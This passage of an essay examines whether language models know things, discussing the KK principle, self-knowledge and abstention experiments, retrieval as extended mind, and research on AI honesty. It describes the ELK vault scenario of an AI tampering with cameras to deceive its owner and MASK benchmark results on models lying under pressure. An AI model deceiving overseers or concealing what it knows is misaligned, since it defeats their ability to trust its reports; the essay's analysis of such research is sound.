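The safety condition explains why knowledge would need such a margin. Das and Salow describe Mr Magoo, who judges the heights of trees. Whenever he judges that a tree is at least a certain height, he could easily have made the same judgement about a tree up to 5 inches shorter. So the most he can know about a 100-inch tree is that it is at least 95 inches tall. Suppose he also believes that he *knows* this. He could easily have believed the same of a 98-inch tree. That tree is also at least 95 inches tall, but he would not know it, because the most he can know about a 98-inch tree is that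 it is at least 93 inches tall. So he could easily have been wrong in thinking that he knew. By this reasoning, he would need a tree of at least 105 inches to know that he knew it was at least 95, because each level of knowledge requires another 5 inches.

Williamson (2013), in *Very Improbable Knowing*, goes further and argues that someone can know something even though her own evidence makes it almost certain that she doesn't. Nora's room gives a mild example. If only whole degrees are possible, what she knows leaves 11 temperatures open, from 65 to 75. She knows that the temperature is in this range only if it is exactly 70. At 71, she would know only that it was between 66 and 76. If her evidence makes all 11 temperatures equally probable, the probability that she knows the temperature is between 65 and 75 is 1 in 11, even though she does know it.

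One reply is to deny that knowledge must be safe. Ram Neta and Guy Rohrbaugh imagine someone who drinks a glass of pure water and judges that it is pure. The man beside her would have poisoned it if he had lost the lottery, but he has just won. She seems to know that her water is pure, although she could easily have been wrong. Many people will find it clearer that Mr Magoo is sometimes wrong about what he knows than that she knows this.

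### Two defences of the principle

Daniel Greco's 2014 defence replaces safety with normality. As Carter sets it out, someone in a certain overall state of mind knows a fact if that fact normally holds whenever she is in that state, and conditions are actually normal. A fuel gauge carries information about the tank in a similar way.

If Nora knows that the temperature is between 65 and 75, then it is normally between 65 and 75 when she is in her present state. Greco assumes that what is normal is also normally normal. So normally, when Nora is in this state, she meets both conditions for knowledge. Her state therefore indicates that she knows the temperature range, just as it indicates the range itself, so she knows that she knows.

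Carter's objection concerns Jaime, who normally gets home between five and six. Normally, whatever time she gets home, arriving up to five minutes later would also have been normal. So if she gets home at 5:59, which is normal, 6:01 would then have been normal too, although it actually isn't. What is normal is therefore not always normally normal. The objection is convincing if what is normal depends on what usually happens, since a slightly different routine would then make slightly different times normal.

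Greco also sets aside the question of belief in his defence, by assuming that whenever a state normally indicates a fact, it leads the thinker to believe that fact. Researchers can't assume this about a language model, because the model might have an internal state that normally occurs only when it has the right answer, without believing anything about what it knows.

Das and Salow defend the KK principle in a way that keeps safety. They think people often find out what they know by considering the world rather than themselves, as the holidaymaker does with her friends' addresses. On this view, people can use the rule

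If *p*, believe that you know that *p*.

Someone *follows* this rule if she starts from something she knows, but merely *tries to follow* it if she starts from something she believes and doesn't know. Following the rule always leads to a true belief. Mr Magoo follows it with the 100-inch tree but would only have tried to follow it with the 98-inch tree. Das and Salow argue that the mistake he could have made with the 98-inch tree therefore has a different basis from his actual belief and doesn't make that belief unsafe.

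Das and Salow support this with an ordinary inference. A woman sees a sheep in a field and infers that the field contains a sheep or a cow. The sheep had nearly escaped. If it had escaped, someone would have told her, falsely, that there was a sheep in the field, and she would have drawn the same conclusion. Surely she still knows that the field contains a sheep or a cow. Das and Salow conclude that a belief inferred from a known premise has a different basis from the same belief inferred from a false one, and that the same should hold for their rule.

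One could instead distinguish the woman's two inferences by their sources, sight and hearsay. That would protect her knowledge but not Mr Magoo's, since he would have relied on sight both times. Das and Salow reply that the source doesn't explain why her conclusion is true, because she would have been right however she had come to know about the sheep. But their own account makes it very easy to know that one knows. A model might add "and I know this" to every answer. If it has beliefs and the concept of knowledge, on their account it may know that it knows the capital of Australia, even though it says the same after every wrong answer.

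This imaginary model also shows that the KK principle implies nothing about recognising ignorance. A person misled by a stopped clock, for example, doesn't know the time and doesn't realise that she doesn't. Experiments on models mostly test whether a model can distinguish what it knows from what it doesn't, which is a more demanding and more useful ability.

### Can a model predict when it will be right?

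The best-known early experiments are in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment, a model answered a question and then estimated the probability that its answer was true. The tasks covered trivia, story completion, arithmetic, word problems and programming. The estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and did so better when the model was larger or first saw several of its own alternative answers.

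Kadavath and colleagues point out that such an estimate is about the world rather than the model. Whether "Canberra" is correct doesn't depend on who proposed it, and these models couldn't distinguish their own words from someone else's.

In a second experiment, the researchers therefore trained an extra component to predict, from the question alone, how often the model would answer it correctly. After training on trivia, the component could also partly predict which mathematics and programming questions the model would get right, but its probabilities for these were often inaccurate. It predicted a higher chance of a correct answer when the prompt included a document relevant to the question.

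The component may have learned only which questions are hard. A teacher can predict that few pupils will know the capital of Palau without knowing anything about a particular pupil's memory. To check this, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had learned from different texts. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's. This is some evidence that the component had information about the model itself, but the difference was small, and the component had learned to make these predictions from examples of the model's own successes and failures.

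### Familiar names and unfamiliar facts

More recently, researchers have looked for signs of self-knowledge that they did not train into a model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two small Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Then they used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many components, only a few of which are active at once.

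Some components were active almost only for known names and others almost only for unknown ones, regardless of what kind of thing was named. One component responded to the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine", but not to the real titles "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine".

The researchers then altered these components in versions of the models trained to chat:

- Strengthening the "unknown" component made Gemma 2 2B refuse almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar names. It also led the model to refuse a question about a famous basketball player.
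- Removing the network's ability to produce that component made refusals much rarer.
- Strengthening the "known" component slightly reduced refusals and made the model invent details about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

The effects were weaker in the 9B model and in Llama 3.1 8B. The "unknown" component also reduced how much later parts of the network used the name when retrieving facts, so it influences retrieval and doesn't just reflect whether retrieval succeeded.

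Anthropic found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model whose method of adding numbers Lindsey and colleagues traced. According to IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*, Claude declined to answer unfamiliar questions by default, but circuits for known names could override that default, sometimes wrongly.

Such an override can easily cause errors, because a familiar name doesn't guarantee that the model has the particular fact. A model's training data may include a great deal about Astrid Lindgren but nothing about her first landlord. If her name alone switches off the refusal, the model will make up an answer when asked who the landlord was. These components detect something closer to familiarity with a person than to knowledge of a particular fact about them.

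Ferrando and colleagues also found a component that was more specific to the question. In an older Gemma model, its activity before an answer helped predict whether the answer would be wrong. When a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the activity was higher before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The component also responded to text about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation.

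But a signal can predict mistakes without being a judgement that one doesn't know, just as a car's oil light predicts engine trouble without the car having a view about its engine. A model would be less like the car if it used the signal widely, for example to hedge its answers and describe what it knows as well as to refuse. The evidence that models do this is mixed. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma whether it was sure it knew a name, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Altering the components changed this answer, but strengthening the "known" one had only a slight effect. So Gemma's network distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones much better than its answers about itself did.

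*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests such self-reports more directly. Because conversation alone can't distinguish a genuine report of an internal state from a plausible invention, the paper inserts the representation of a known concept into a model's activations and observes whether this changes what the model reports about itself. In some cases, models noticed the inserted concept and named it correctly, which suggests that their self-reports are not always invented. But a model could notice that a concept is active without knowing that its answer is right, just as a person can notice that she is thinking of Sydney without knowing whether it is Australia's capital.

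### Rewarding "I don't know"

Some tests measure whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't have the answer. In AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues' test of 6,000 hard questions, a model loses points for wrong answers but not for declining. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a score of zero means, as CodingFleet (2026) explains, that a model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

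Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest share of right answers, 57%, but scored only 20 on the test, according to Artificial Analysis, which runs it. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 33 with fewer right answers. After Gemini 4 came out, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published figures.

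| Model | Right answers | Score | Wrong answers | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 57% | 20 | about 37% | about 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (highest reasoning setting) | 68% | 46 | about 22% | about 10% |

Even Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer, rather than no answer, to about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. It answered more questions correctly than GPT-5.5 and gave fewer wrong answers, but the score alone doesn't separate these two improvements.

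A separate measure, the hallucination rate, is meant to show how often a model answers wrongly when it should have declined. But in one 2026 ranking by Artificial Analysis, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model can achieve such a rate without recognising what it knows, by declining to answer nearly every question.

Like the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues propose, this one can reward answers that aren't knowledge. A model that is right 60% of the time on a kind of question gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points per answer.

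If a model declines most of the questions it would get wrong, users have better reason to believe the answers it does give, whether or not the model judges anything. In the same way, they would trust a thermometer more if it went blank whenever it was faulty. When Fable 5.1 gave a clearly right or wrong answer to these hard questions, it was right about three times in four, and GPT-5.5 was right about three times in five.

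### Do models understand "know" and "believe"?

A model would need the concept of knowledge to judge that it knows something. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024), a preprint later published in a journal, tested how 15 models handle the words "know" and "believe". The models were from 2024 or earlier and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers collected 1,000 sentences from ten subjects, half true and half false, and inserted each into 13 kinds of question.

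One question had the form "I believe that *p*. Do I believe that *p*?" The right answer is yes whether or not *p* is true. The models answered correctly 92.1% of the time when *p* was true but only 54.4% when it was false. For example, when a user said they believed that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, GPT-4o answered that it was impossible to determine whether the user believed this. When the false belief belonged to someone called James or Mary, the models were right 80.7% of the time.

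Suzgun and colleagues conclude that models have trouble separating what a person believes from what is true. But models do worse with "I believe" than with "James believes", which suggests another possible cause. Developers train models to correct users' mistakes, so a model may try to correct a false belief the user states, even when the question is only whether the user holds it.

The models also had trouble with the fact that only truths can be known, especially when asked whether James knows that Mary knows something. They confirmed true statements more accurately when "I know" introduced them. Suzgun and colleagues think this shows too much reliance on surface wording, but "know" is a factive verb, so it is reasonable to treat "I know that *p*" as some reason to accept *p*.

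Using the word "know" correctly is different from knowing things. A two-year-old can know where her shoes are before she understands the word. GPT-4o's mistake about the user's belief is therefore no evidence that it doesn't know what causes arthritis. The mistake matters more to whether GPT-4o knows that it knows, because Das and Salow's version of the KK principle applies only to thinkers who have the concept of knowledge and can use what they know in reasoning.

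### What poor self-knowledge shows

Under the KK principle, knowing something requires knowing that you know it. If this held without exception, a model that didn't know that it knew Australia's capital wouldn't know the capital, and a two-year-old too young to think about her own knowledge wouldn't know where her shoes are.

If the KK principle fails for people, this inference fails for models too. Mr Magoo knows that the tree is at least 95 inches tall even if he is in no position to know that he knows it. Likewise, Gemma may know facts about LeBron James even though, when asked whether it is sure it knows a name, it also leans towards "yes" for a name about which it got every tested fact wrong. Those answers show that Gemma is bad at recognising its own ignorance, but they don't show that it is ignorant about LeBron James.

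Defences of the principle don't much help sceptics about model knowledge either. Das and Salow's version doesn't apply to a model without the concept of knowledge, so such a model's lack of self-knowledge doesn't show that it lacks other knowledge. If a model has the concept, then on their account it can still know that it knows about LeBron James, even if it falsely claims to know unfamiliar names.

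## Who knows when a model looks things up or uses tools?

An employee asks her company's chatbot how long she can keep unused holiday from last year. It answers that she can keep it until 31 March and cites page 14 of the staff handbook. The language model behind the chatbot never processed the handbook in training, so its weights don't contain the rule. The system found it by retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with the help of documents fetched at the time of the question:

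1. **Query.** The program turns her question into a search query.
2. **Fetched passages.** A search program compares the query with an index of short passages and returns the closest matches.
3. **Answer.** The program adds these passages to the prompt, and the model generates an answer from the longer text.
4. **Citation.** The model, or a separate program, attaches a reference to one or more passages.

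Several candidates could be said to know the rule:

- the model, while it has the passage in its prompt;
- the model together with the documents it can search;
- the company, which adopted the rule;
- the employee, once she has read the answer;
- nobody, at least before she asked, if the manager who wrote the handbook has retired and everyone else has forgotten page 14.

More than one of these can be right. A person who looks up a rule in a handbook comes to know it. If models have beliefs at all, a model that looks something up may come to know it too, but only for the length of the conversation.

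### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a thinker and a document could hold a belief together. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) describes two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that it is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address in it and walks there too.

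Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened his notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled it, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. On their view, information counts as a belief because of its role in guiding what someone does, and information outside the skull can play that role. Otto's twin has an identical brain but a notebook that gives 51st Street, so he believes the museum is there instead. Similarly, if two companies run the same language model with different handbooks, and one system answers "31 March" while the other answers "30 June", only the handbooks explain the difference.

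Clark and Chalmers list four features that support counting the contents of Otto's notebook as his beliefs. They think the fourth may not be necessary, since people might acquire beliefs without consciously endorsing them. The table applies all four to resources a language model might use. In the table, a memory file is a text file in which an AI system keeps notes from one conversation to the next.

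| Feature of Otto's notebook | Search index | Memory file | Calculator |
|---|---|---|---|
| He rarely acts without it when it is relevant | Only if the system searches every time | Yes, if the program loads it into every conversation | Only if the model doesn't do sums by itself |
| He can easily get the information | Not if a badly worded query misses the passage | Yes, if the file is short | Yes |
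| He automatically endorses what he finds | Often, but passages may conflict | Usually | Usually |
| He endorsed the information in the past | No, other people wrote it | Perhaps, if the model wrote the note itself | No, each result is new |

The memory file comes closest to the notebook. The search index does worse, and Clark and Chalmers thought the Internet would usually fail several of these tests for being part of a person's mind. The calculator differs from both because it doesn't store facts. The philosopher Gertler explains that, on their theory, a calculator that someone always carries and consistently uses may be part of her mental processing. That is different from containing her beliefs.

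Requiring that beliefs be automatically endorsed can exclude information in a person's own head. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* imagines Dotto, who always thinks of the right name when he sees a face but never trusts it. Under this requirement, Dotto doesn't believe the names he thinks of. He resembles Radford's examinee Jean, who took his correct dates for guesses, so anyone who thinks Jean knew the dates will probably think Dotto knows the names.

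A more serious difficulty is that Otto already has a mind for the notebook to extend. He has plans, wishes and many other beliefs, and the notebook matters because of how he uses it. The argument doesn't show that adding a notebook to something without a mind would give it beliefs. Someone who denies that language models believe anything can therefore accept all that Clark and Chalmers write about Otto. But if models do have thin beliefs, a memory file seems as good a place for them as the weights.

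### Accepting a source and catching its mistakes

Otto could believe what is in his notebook without knowing it. According to a review of the collection *Extended Epistemology*, Pritchard holds that an external device can contribute to someone's knowledge only if she has integrated it into her cognitive character, roughly her settled abilities for forming beliefs. He requires ability rather than intellectual virtue, so Otto needn't be especially conscientious. Wheeler points out in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* that philosophers who tie knowledge to deserving credit for a true belief usually assume that the relevant abilities are inside the head. Theories of extended cognition challenge that assumption.

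A pupil's use of a calculator shows what integration might involve. Suppose she wants to add 36 and 59 but presses the wrong key and gets 2,124. She is using the calculator well if she sees that this is far too big, but its reliability is hardly her own ability if she would accept any number on the display. By this standard, a model has integrated a calculator if it uses one for sums it would otherwise get wrong, enters the right numbers and rejects absurd results.

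People meet Pritchard's demand while still endorsing their own memories automatically. The two seem to conflict, because a thinker who accepts everything from a source will also accept its mistakes. But people accept their memories by default and become suspicious when one makes no sense.

Researchers can test whether models treat documents this way by giving them false ones. ClashEval, a 2024 study by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, tested six models on more than 1,200 questions about topics such as drug doses and Olympic records. The models replaced their correct answers with the document's false ones more than 60% of the time. They did so less often when the false answer was far from the truth, and more often when they had given their own answer a low probability. This looks like some integration, but not enough to catch most plausible errors. Conflicting passages did less damage in Kim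 and colleagues' experiment on science questions.

Documents that contain nothing false can also do harm. Hailey Joren and colleagues reported in 2025 that models became less likely to decline a question when given passages without enough information to answer it. All these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may handle documents better.

A model is sometimes right to adopt a document's answer over what it learned in training. If a company changed its holiday rule last week, the model should follow the new handbook. A high rate of agreement with documents therefore counts against a model only if it had some way to tell that the documents were wrong.

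### Did the cited document produce the answer?

A model may cite a document that did not influence its answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation *correct* if the document supports the statement, and *faithful* only if the document also influenced the statement. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model could write "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then cite a fetched page that contains the same answer. The citation would be correct but unfaithful, much as a person can have a good reason for a belief without holding it for that reason.

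Some systems write the answer first and look for supporting documents afterwards, so their citations can't show how they reached it. Wallat and colleagues studied a system whose citations had a better chance of being faithful. It used Command-R+, a model the company Cohere had trained to give cited answers. For each question, a keyword search fetched 30 short passages from Wikipedia, a second program kept the best five, and Command-R+ answered from those.

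The researchers then took a short phrase that Command-R+ had supported with a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another document. They ran the system again to see whether it would cite that document for the phrase, although the bare phrase supports nothing. When Command-R+ repeated the phrase in its answer, it cited the altered document at these rates:

| Document to which the researchers added the phrase | Cited for the phrase |
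|---|---|
| A random document | 12% |
| One that Command-R+ had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One that it had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper concludes that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but its experiment doesn't show this. The 57% is how often Command-R+ cited documents that the researchers had altered to get it to cite them, and its ordinary citations may be faithful much more often. An unfaithful citation also doesn't prove that the answer came from training. The model could have found the answer in the right passage and then cited another one containing the same words. A more direct test would be to change the fact in the cited passage and see whether the answer changes. The researchers list this as a requirement for faithful citation, but they didn't test it.

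Their results do show that Command-R+ sometimes chose citations by matching words, so a citation doesn't prove that the system got its answer from the cited page. But if the employee opens page 14 and reads the rule there, she no longer needs to know how the model arrived at "31 March".

### Ships, journals and teams of agents

Groups of people often produce results that no member could produce alone. In *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described how a US Navy navigation team worked out their ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship measured the directions of landmarks. Another sailor recorded the directions, and a plotter drew them as lines on a chart to find where they crossed. Nobody did the whole job, but the plotter could see the result, so at least one person knew where the ship was.

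In a team of AI agents, there may be no plotter. Suppose one agent finds that a supplier's contract ended in May, and another finds that the supplier's latest invoice is for work done in June. Together these facts imply that the invoice is for work outside the contract, but neither agent has both of them. Logicians would say that the team has *distributed knowledge* of this conclusion, assuming that the agents know anything. Let *R*ᵢ be the set of situations that agent *i* can't rule out. Agent *i* knows *p* if *p* is true in every situation in *R*ᵢ. A group of *n* agents has distributed knowledge of *p* if *p* is true in every situation in

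*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂ ∩ … ∩ *R*ₙ,

the situations that no member can rule out. The definition captures what the agents could work out by sharing everything they know. If they never share it, the company may simply pay the invoice, so it would be odd to say that the team knew.

Alexander Bird argued in *Social Knowing* (2010) that a group can know something that none of its members has in mind. He imagined a Dr N. who publishes a discovery in a scientific journal. Years later, Dr N. has died, and everyone who read the paper has died or forgotten it. Then another scientist finds the paper through an index and uses the discovery. Bird thinks science knew the result all along. He compares the role of knowledge in a group to its role in a person. To know something, the group must have procedures that produce statements, check that they are true and make them available for action or further research.

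On Bird's view, the company plausibly knows its holiday rule even if all its managers have forgotten it, because it adopted the rule deliberately, stores it where staff can find it and applies it when they ask. A team of agents could also know its conclusions if it checked and used them. A sceptic will reply that until someone opened the journal, people could find out what Dr N. had discovered but did not yet know it. This is much the same dispute as the one over whether Otto believes what is in his closed notebook.

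A scientist who relies on colleagues might also have the knowledge herself, if their work counts as part of her extended abilities. Pritchard argues in the *Symposium on Pritchard’s Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge* that there are more options here than one might think. Hila would set a higher standard for a community, because in Hila's theory only reasons that people can reflect on produce knowledge. Hila worries that as models become more reliable, people will try less to understand the grounds for the models' answers, which could leave a community with more correct beliefs but fewer people able to defend them.

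### Learning from a source that knows nothing

Suppose that neither the model nor the company knows anything. It might seem that the employee can't learn the rule from the chatbot, because nobody can pass on knowledge they don't have. Many philosophers have accepted a principle of this kind:

If a hearer believes *p* solely because a speaker said so, and the hearer knows *p*, then the speaker knows *p*.

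In *Counter-Closure Principles in the Age of Complex Software Systems*, Baggio discusses this principle and a similar one about inference. According to the second, someone who knows a conclusion solely by inferring it from a premise must know the premise. Ted Warfield gives a simple counterexample to it. A man reads 2:58 on his watch and infers that he isn't late for a meeting at seven. It is actually 2:57, so his premise is false, but he surely knows that he isn't late. Baggio's explanation is that if the man discovered the error, he could fall back on the belief that it was about 2:58. In *Knowledge from Falsehoods Reconsidered*, Baggio argues that the principle about inference is untenable.

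Jennifer Lackey's counterexample to the principle about testimony is Stella, the creationist teacher whose pupils learn about evolution from her although she doesn't believe in it. Baggio argues that people can likewise learn from an AI system that has no beliefs. In his example, doctors have failed for five years to explain a patient's muscle weakness and pain. A medical AI suggests stiff-person syndrome, a rare neurological disorder, and recommends an antibody test that helps confirm it.

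That example is weaker than Stella's. The AI suggests only that the patient might have the disorder, and the doctors know that he does only once they are also relying on the test. Baggio answers that the AI had already given them some understanding, but a promising hypothesis is not yet knowledge. A better example is a more ordinary one, in which someone asks a chatbot for the capital of Australia, reads "Canberra" and believes it for no other reason. If the chatbot is reliable on such questions, she seems to know the capital in the way Stella's pupils know about evolution.

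One could save part of the principle by requiring only that someone at the start of the chain knew the fact. Many people know that Canberra is the capital, so the user could then learn it through a model that knew nothing. Baggio argues that AI systems can also start such chains. He cites AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicted protein structures that biologists had been unable to work out. But biologists trust AlphaFold largely because its predictions have matched structures they measured in other ways, which is closer to trusting an instrument than to taking someone's word.

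Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot gives testimony at all. Some hold that a speaker must intend to testify or be answerable for what she says. According to *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka 2024), Lackey requires that testimony be reliable, not that the speaker have knowledge, but she still denies that machines can testify. Baggio replies that we can judge an AI system's answers without holding it responsible, just as we judge a heart by how well it pumps blood, though by that test a thermometer might also count as testifying.

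A user can gain knowledge from a chatbot whether or not it testifies. If it does, Stella's case suggests that it need not know what it tells the user. If it doesn't, the principle about speakers and hearers doesn't apply, and the user can learn from it as she would from an instrument. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues treat beliefs based on chatbots as a kind of instrumental belief, though they stress that chatbots, unlike thermometers, answer follow-up questions.

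Users can also improve on an unreliable source by rejecting some of its answers. Iizuka gives a simple model of this. Let *a* be the share of the AI's answers that are true, and *b* the probability that the user correctly judges whether an answer is true. She believes only the answers that she judges to be true. The probability that such a belief is true is then

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

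If the AI is right 60% of the time and the user judges its answers correctly 90% of the time, about 93% of the beliefs she forms are true. Iizuka cautions that nobody yet knows how well people can tell an AI's right answers from its wrong ones, since its mistakes may lack the usual signs that a person is mistaken or dishonest.

How well a user can filter also depends on what she already knows. In March 2023, ChatGPT told Heersmink or one of his co-authors that the *Mona Lisa* dated from 1802. Anyone who knows roughly when Leonardo lived would reject that. But someone who asks about an author she has never heard of may do no better than chance at spotting a wrong birthplace. Then *b* is 0.5, and her beliefs are true 60% of the time, as often as the AI's answers.

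## Why does research on honesty speak of what models know?

A user with a rough idea of the right answer can reject some of a model's wrong ones. She can't do this when the model has information she lacks and gives a wrong answer that looks right to her. Researchers who study honesty in AI systems usually describe such a model as *knowing* something it doesn't report. Few mean to take sides in epistemology by using the word. For example, *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page by the research group EleutherAI, refers in one sentence first to models' beliefs and then to what they know.

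### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known version of the problem. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system, the *predictor*, uses camera footage and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people.

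Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera, so the predicted footage looks perfect. The owner could install more cameras, but a capable enough system might fool those too. To predict the footage correctly, however, the predictor must have accounted for the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore say that it "knows" about the tampering, and they ask how to train it to tell the owner.

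An obvious method is to add a *reporter*, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on simple cases in which they were sure of the answer. But two very different reporters could pass this training:

- A **direct translator** puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. It answers "no" when the thief has replaced the diamond with a picture.
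- A **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from the footage. It answers "yes".

Both reporters give the same answers in every case that people can judge. If the people labelling the training examples make a mistake, the human simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistake. Favouring simple or fast reporters may not help either, because imitating a person's reasoning could be simpler and faster than translating if the predictor describes the world in terms very unlike ours.

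The generality problem has practical consequences in the vault example, because the human simulator is perfectly reliable in the cases people can check and unreliable in the ones where they need it. An owner who relies on it learns no more than she could from the camera. With a direct translator, she could learn that the diamond is gone, even if the predictor had no beliefs. But she would need some reason to think she had a direct translator, and its record on easy cases doesn't provide one.

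### What "know" means in the vault

Christiano and colleagues admit that they have no formal definition of knowledge and leave the final verdict to human judgement. They do list features that together strongly suggest that a model knows one answer to be better than another. The main ones are:

- The question is clearly about something real, and the two answers differ greatly.
- That real thing matters to how well the model does at its training task.
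- Some feature of the model's computation reliably goes with the real thing, and the model does better because of this.
- The same feature helps the model in the case at hand.
- The model understands how people talk about the matter.

The list doesn't mention belief, reasons or awareness. It most resembles the externalist theories, especially Sosa's, on which a success must be due to a competence. A successful probe isn't enough to satisfy it, because the information must also contribute to what the model does. An announcement that Gerlach posted for a talk by Christiano gives a simpler version of the idea, in which a video model may work out the positions and speeds of objects because this helps it predict the next frame. The announcement calls such information the model's latent "knowledge", with quotation marks around the second word.

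An example from Christiano and colleagues shows that the word "know" fits some cases only loosely. In it, an AI system explains influenza by viruses, while the people questioning it believe that miasma, or bad air, causes disease. If ten guests fall ill after a party, Christiano and colleagues would want the system to answer that miasma was present, because the pattern these people attribute to miasma has a real cause. But nobody can know that miasma was present, because miasma does not exist. The researchers consider such cases too unclear to count against any method. That is reasonable for their vault example, where everyone agrees on what a missing diamond is.

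### Truthfulness, honesty and lies

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) avoids the question of what models know by separating two standards. A system is *truthful* if what it says is true, and *honest* if it believes what it says. The paper recommends truthfulness as the standard for AI, mainly because people can check it without settling what it means for an AI system to believe something.

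Evans and colleagues also see a loophole in requiring honesty. If developers reward a sales system for praising a product and penalise it for saying what it doesn't believe, it may come to believe that the product is excellent. They call this strategic delusion. Since no system can be right about everything, they propose a rule against *negligent falsehoods*, which are false statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as too likely to be false.

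Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, chose to measure honesty instead. They argue that developers often present tests of accuracy as tests of honesty, so that a model seems more honest merely because it has learned more facts. MASK stands for "Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge", but the test actually compares a model's statements with its beliefs. It has three steps:

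1. A prompt puts pressure on the model to state something false, for example about the US poverty rate in 2020.
2. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, two further questions check related details. If the answers are inconsistent, the model counts as having no belief.
3. Another language model identifies the claim that each answer makes, and a program compares the claims.

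The model has lied if its statement under pressure differs from its belief. A separate accuracy score compares the belief with the truth. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), which uses the benchmark, lists six types of pressure, including asking a model to repeat an earlier falsehood, make up statistics, or continue a draft that contains false claims.

Ren and colleagues tested 30 models on 1,500 examples. Among the ten whose lie rates they list, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 26.6% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. They didn't count evasive replies as lies, and none of the models whose results they show was plainly honest in more than 46% of cases. Models trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). These models date from early 2025 or earlier,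 so the rates may not hold for current ones.

These false statements may not all be lies. On the definition that Ren and colleagues adopt, a liar intends someone to accept the statement as true. They built that intention into the scenarios but did not check whether the model had it, so a model that drafts a misleading press release on request may be more like a ghostwriter than a liar. When they asked GPT-4o about its statements afterwards, without the pressure, its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdict 83.6% of the time. GPT-4o therefore usually rejected the false statements once the pressure was gone, but it may have been judging the text afresh rather than recalling that it had lied.

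### Is "know" the right word?

One reason to speak of knowledge is that the most worrying cases are those in which the model has the right answer and conceals it. The owner of the diamond gains nothing from hearing the predictor's mistakes. But honesty also applies to mistaken beliefs. Suppose a model believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and writes "Canberra" to mislead a user. By MASK's definition it has lied, although its statement is true. Evans and colleagues would not call this a lie, because they define lies as false statements. The user has the right answer, but she has no more reason to trust the model than if it had succeeded in misleading her. A model that believes the capital is Sydney and says so is honest, although it is wrong.

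Another reason is that "know" is factive, meaning that only truths can be known, and this gives researchers something to check. They can compare a method's results with an answer key, whereas nobody has a key to a model's beliefs. But the answer key shows only whether an answer is true. A method that correctly detected a model's mistaken belief about Sydney would be scored as wrong, while one that gave right answers about things the model had never learned would be scored as right. Researchers also have no answer key for cases like the vault.

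"Know" may also seem to commit researchers to less about minds, though taken literally it commits them to more. Christiano and colleagues like that questions about tampering concern the outside world, and not what an AI system is "trying" to do or whether it is "lying". But if the entailment thesis is right, whatever knows something also believes it, at least in a thin sense. Fierro and colleagues report that Peter Hase and colleagues chose to study models' beliefs for this sort of reason, arguing that on the traditional view of knowledge it is harder to say that a model knows something than that it believes it.

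Saying that a system "knows" something is the more modest claim only if "knows" means that the system has the information and uses it. That meaning is enough for the vault example, and "knows" is shorter than the full description. The word does harm only if someone concludes from it that the predictor has a justified belief or is deliberately deceiving the owner.

### Searching for truth without an answer key

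In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to read answers from a model's activations without labels showing which answers were right. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, uses the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

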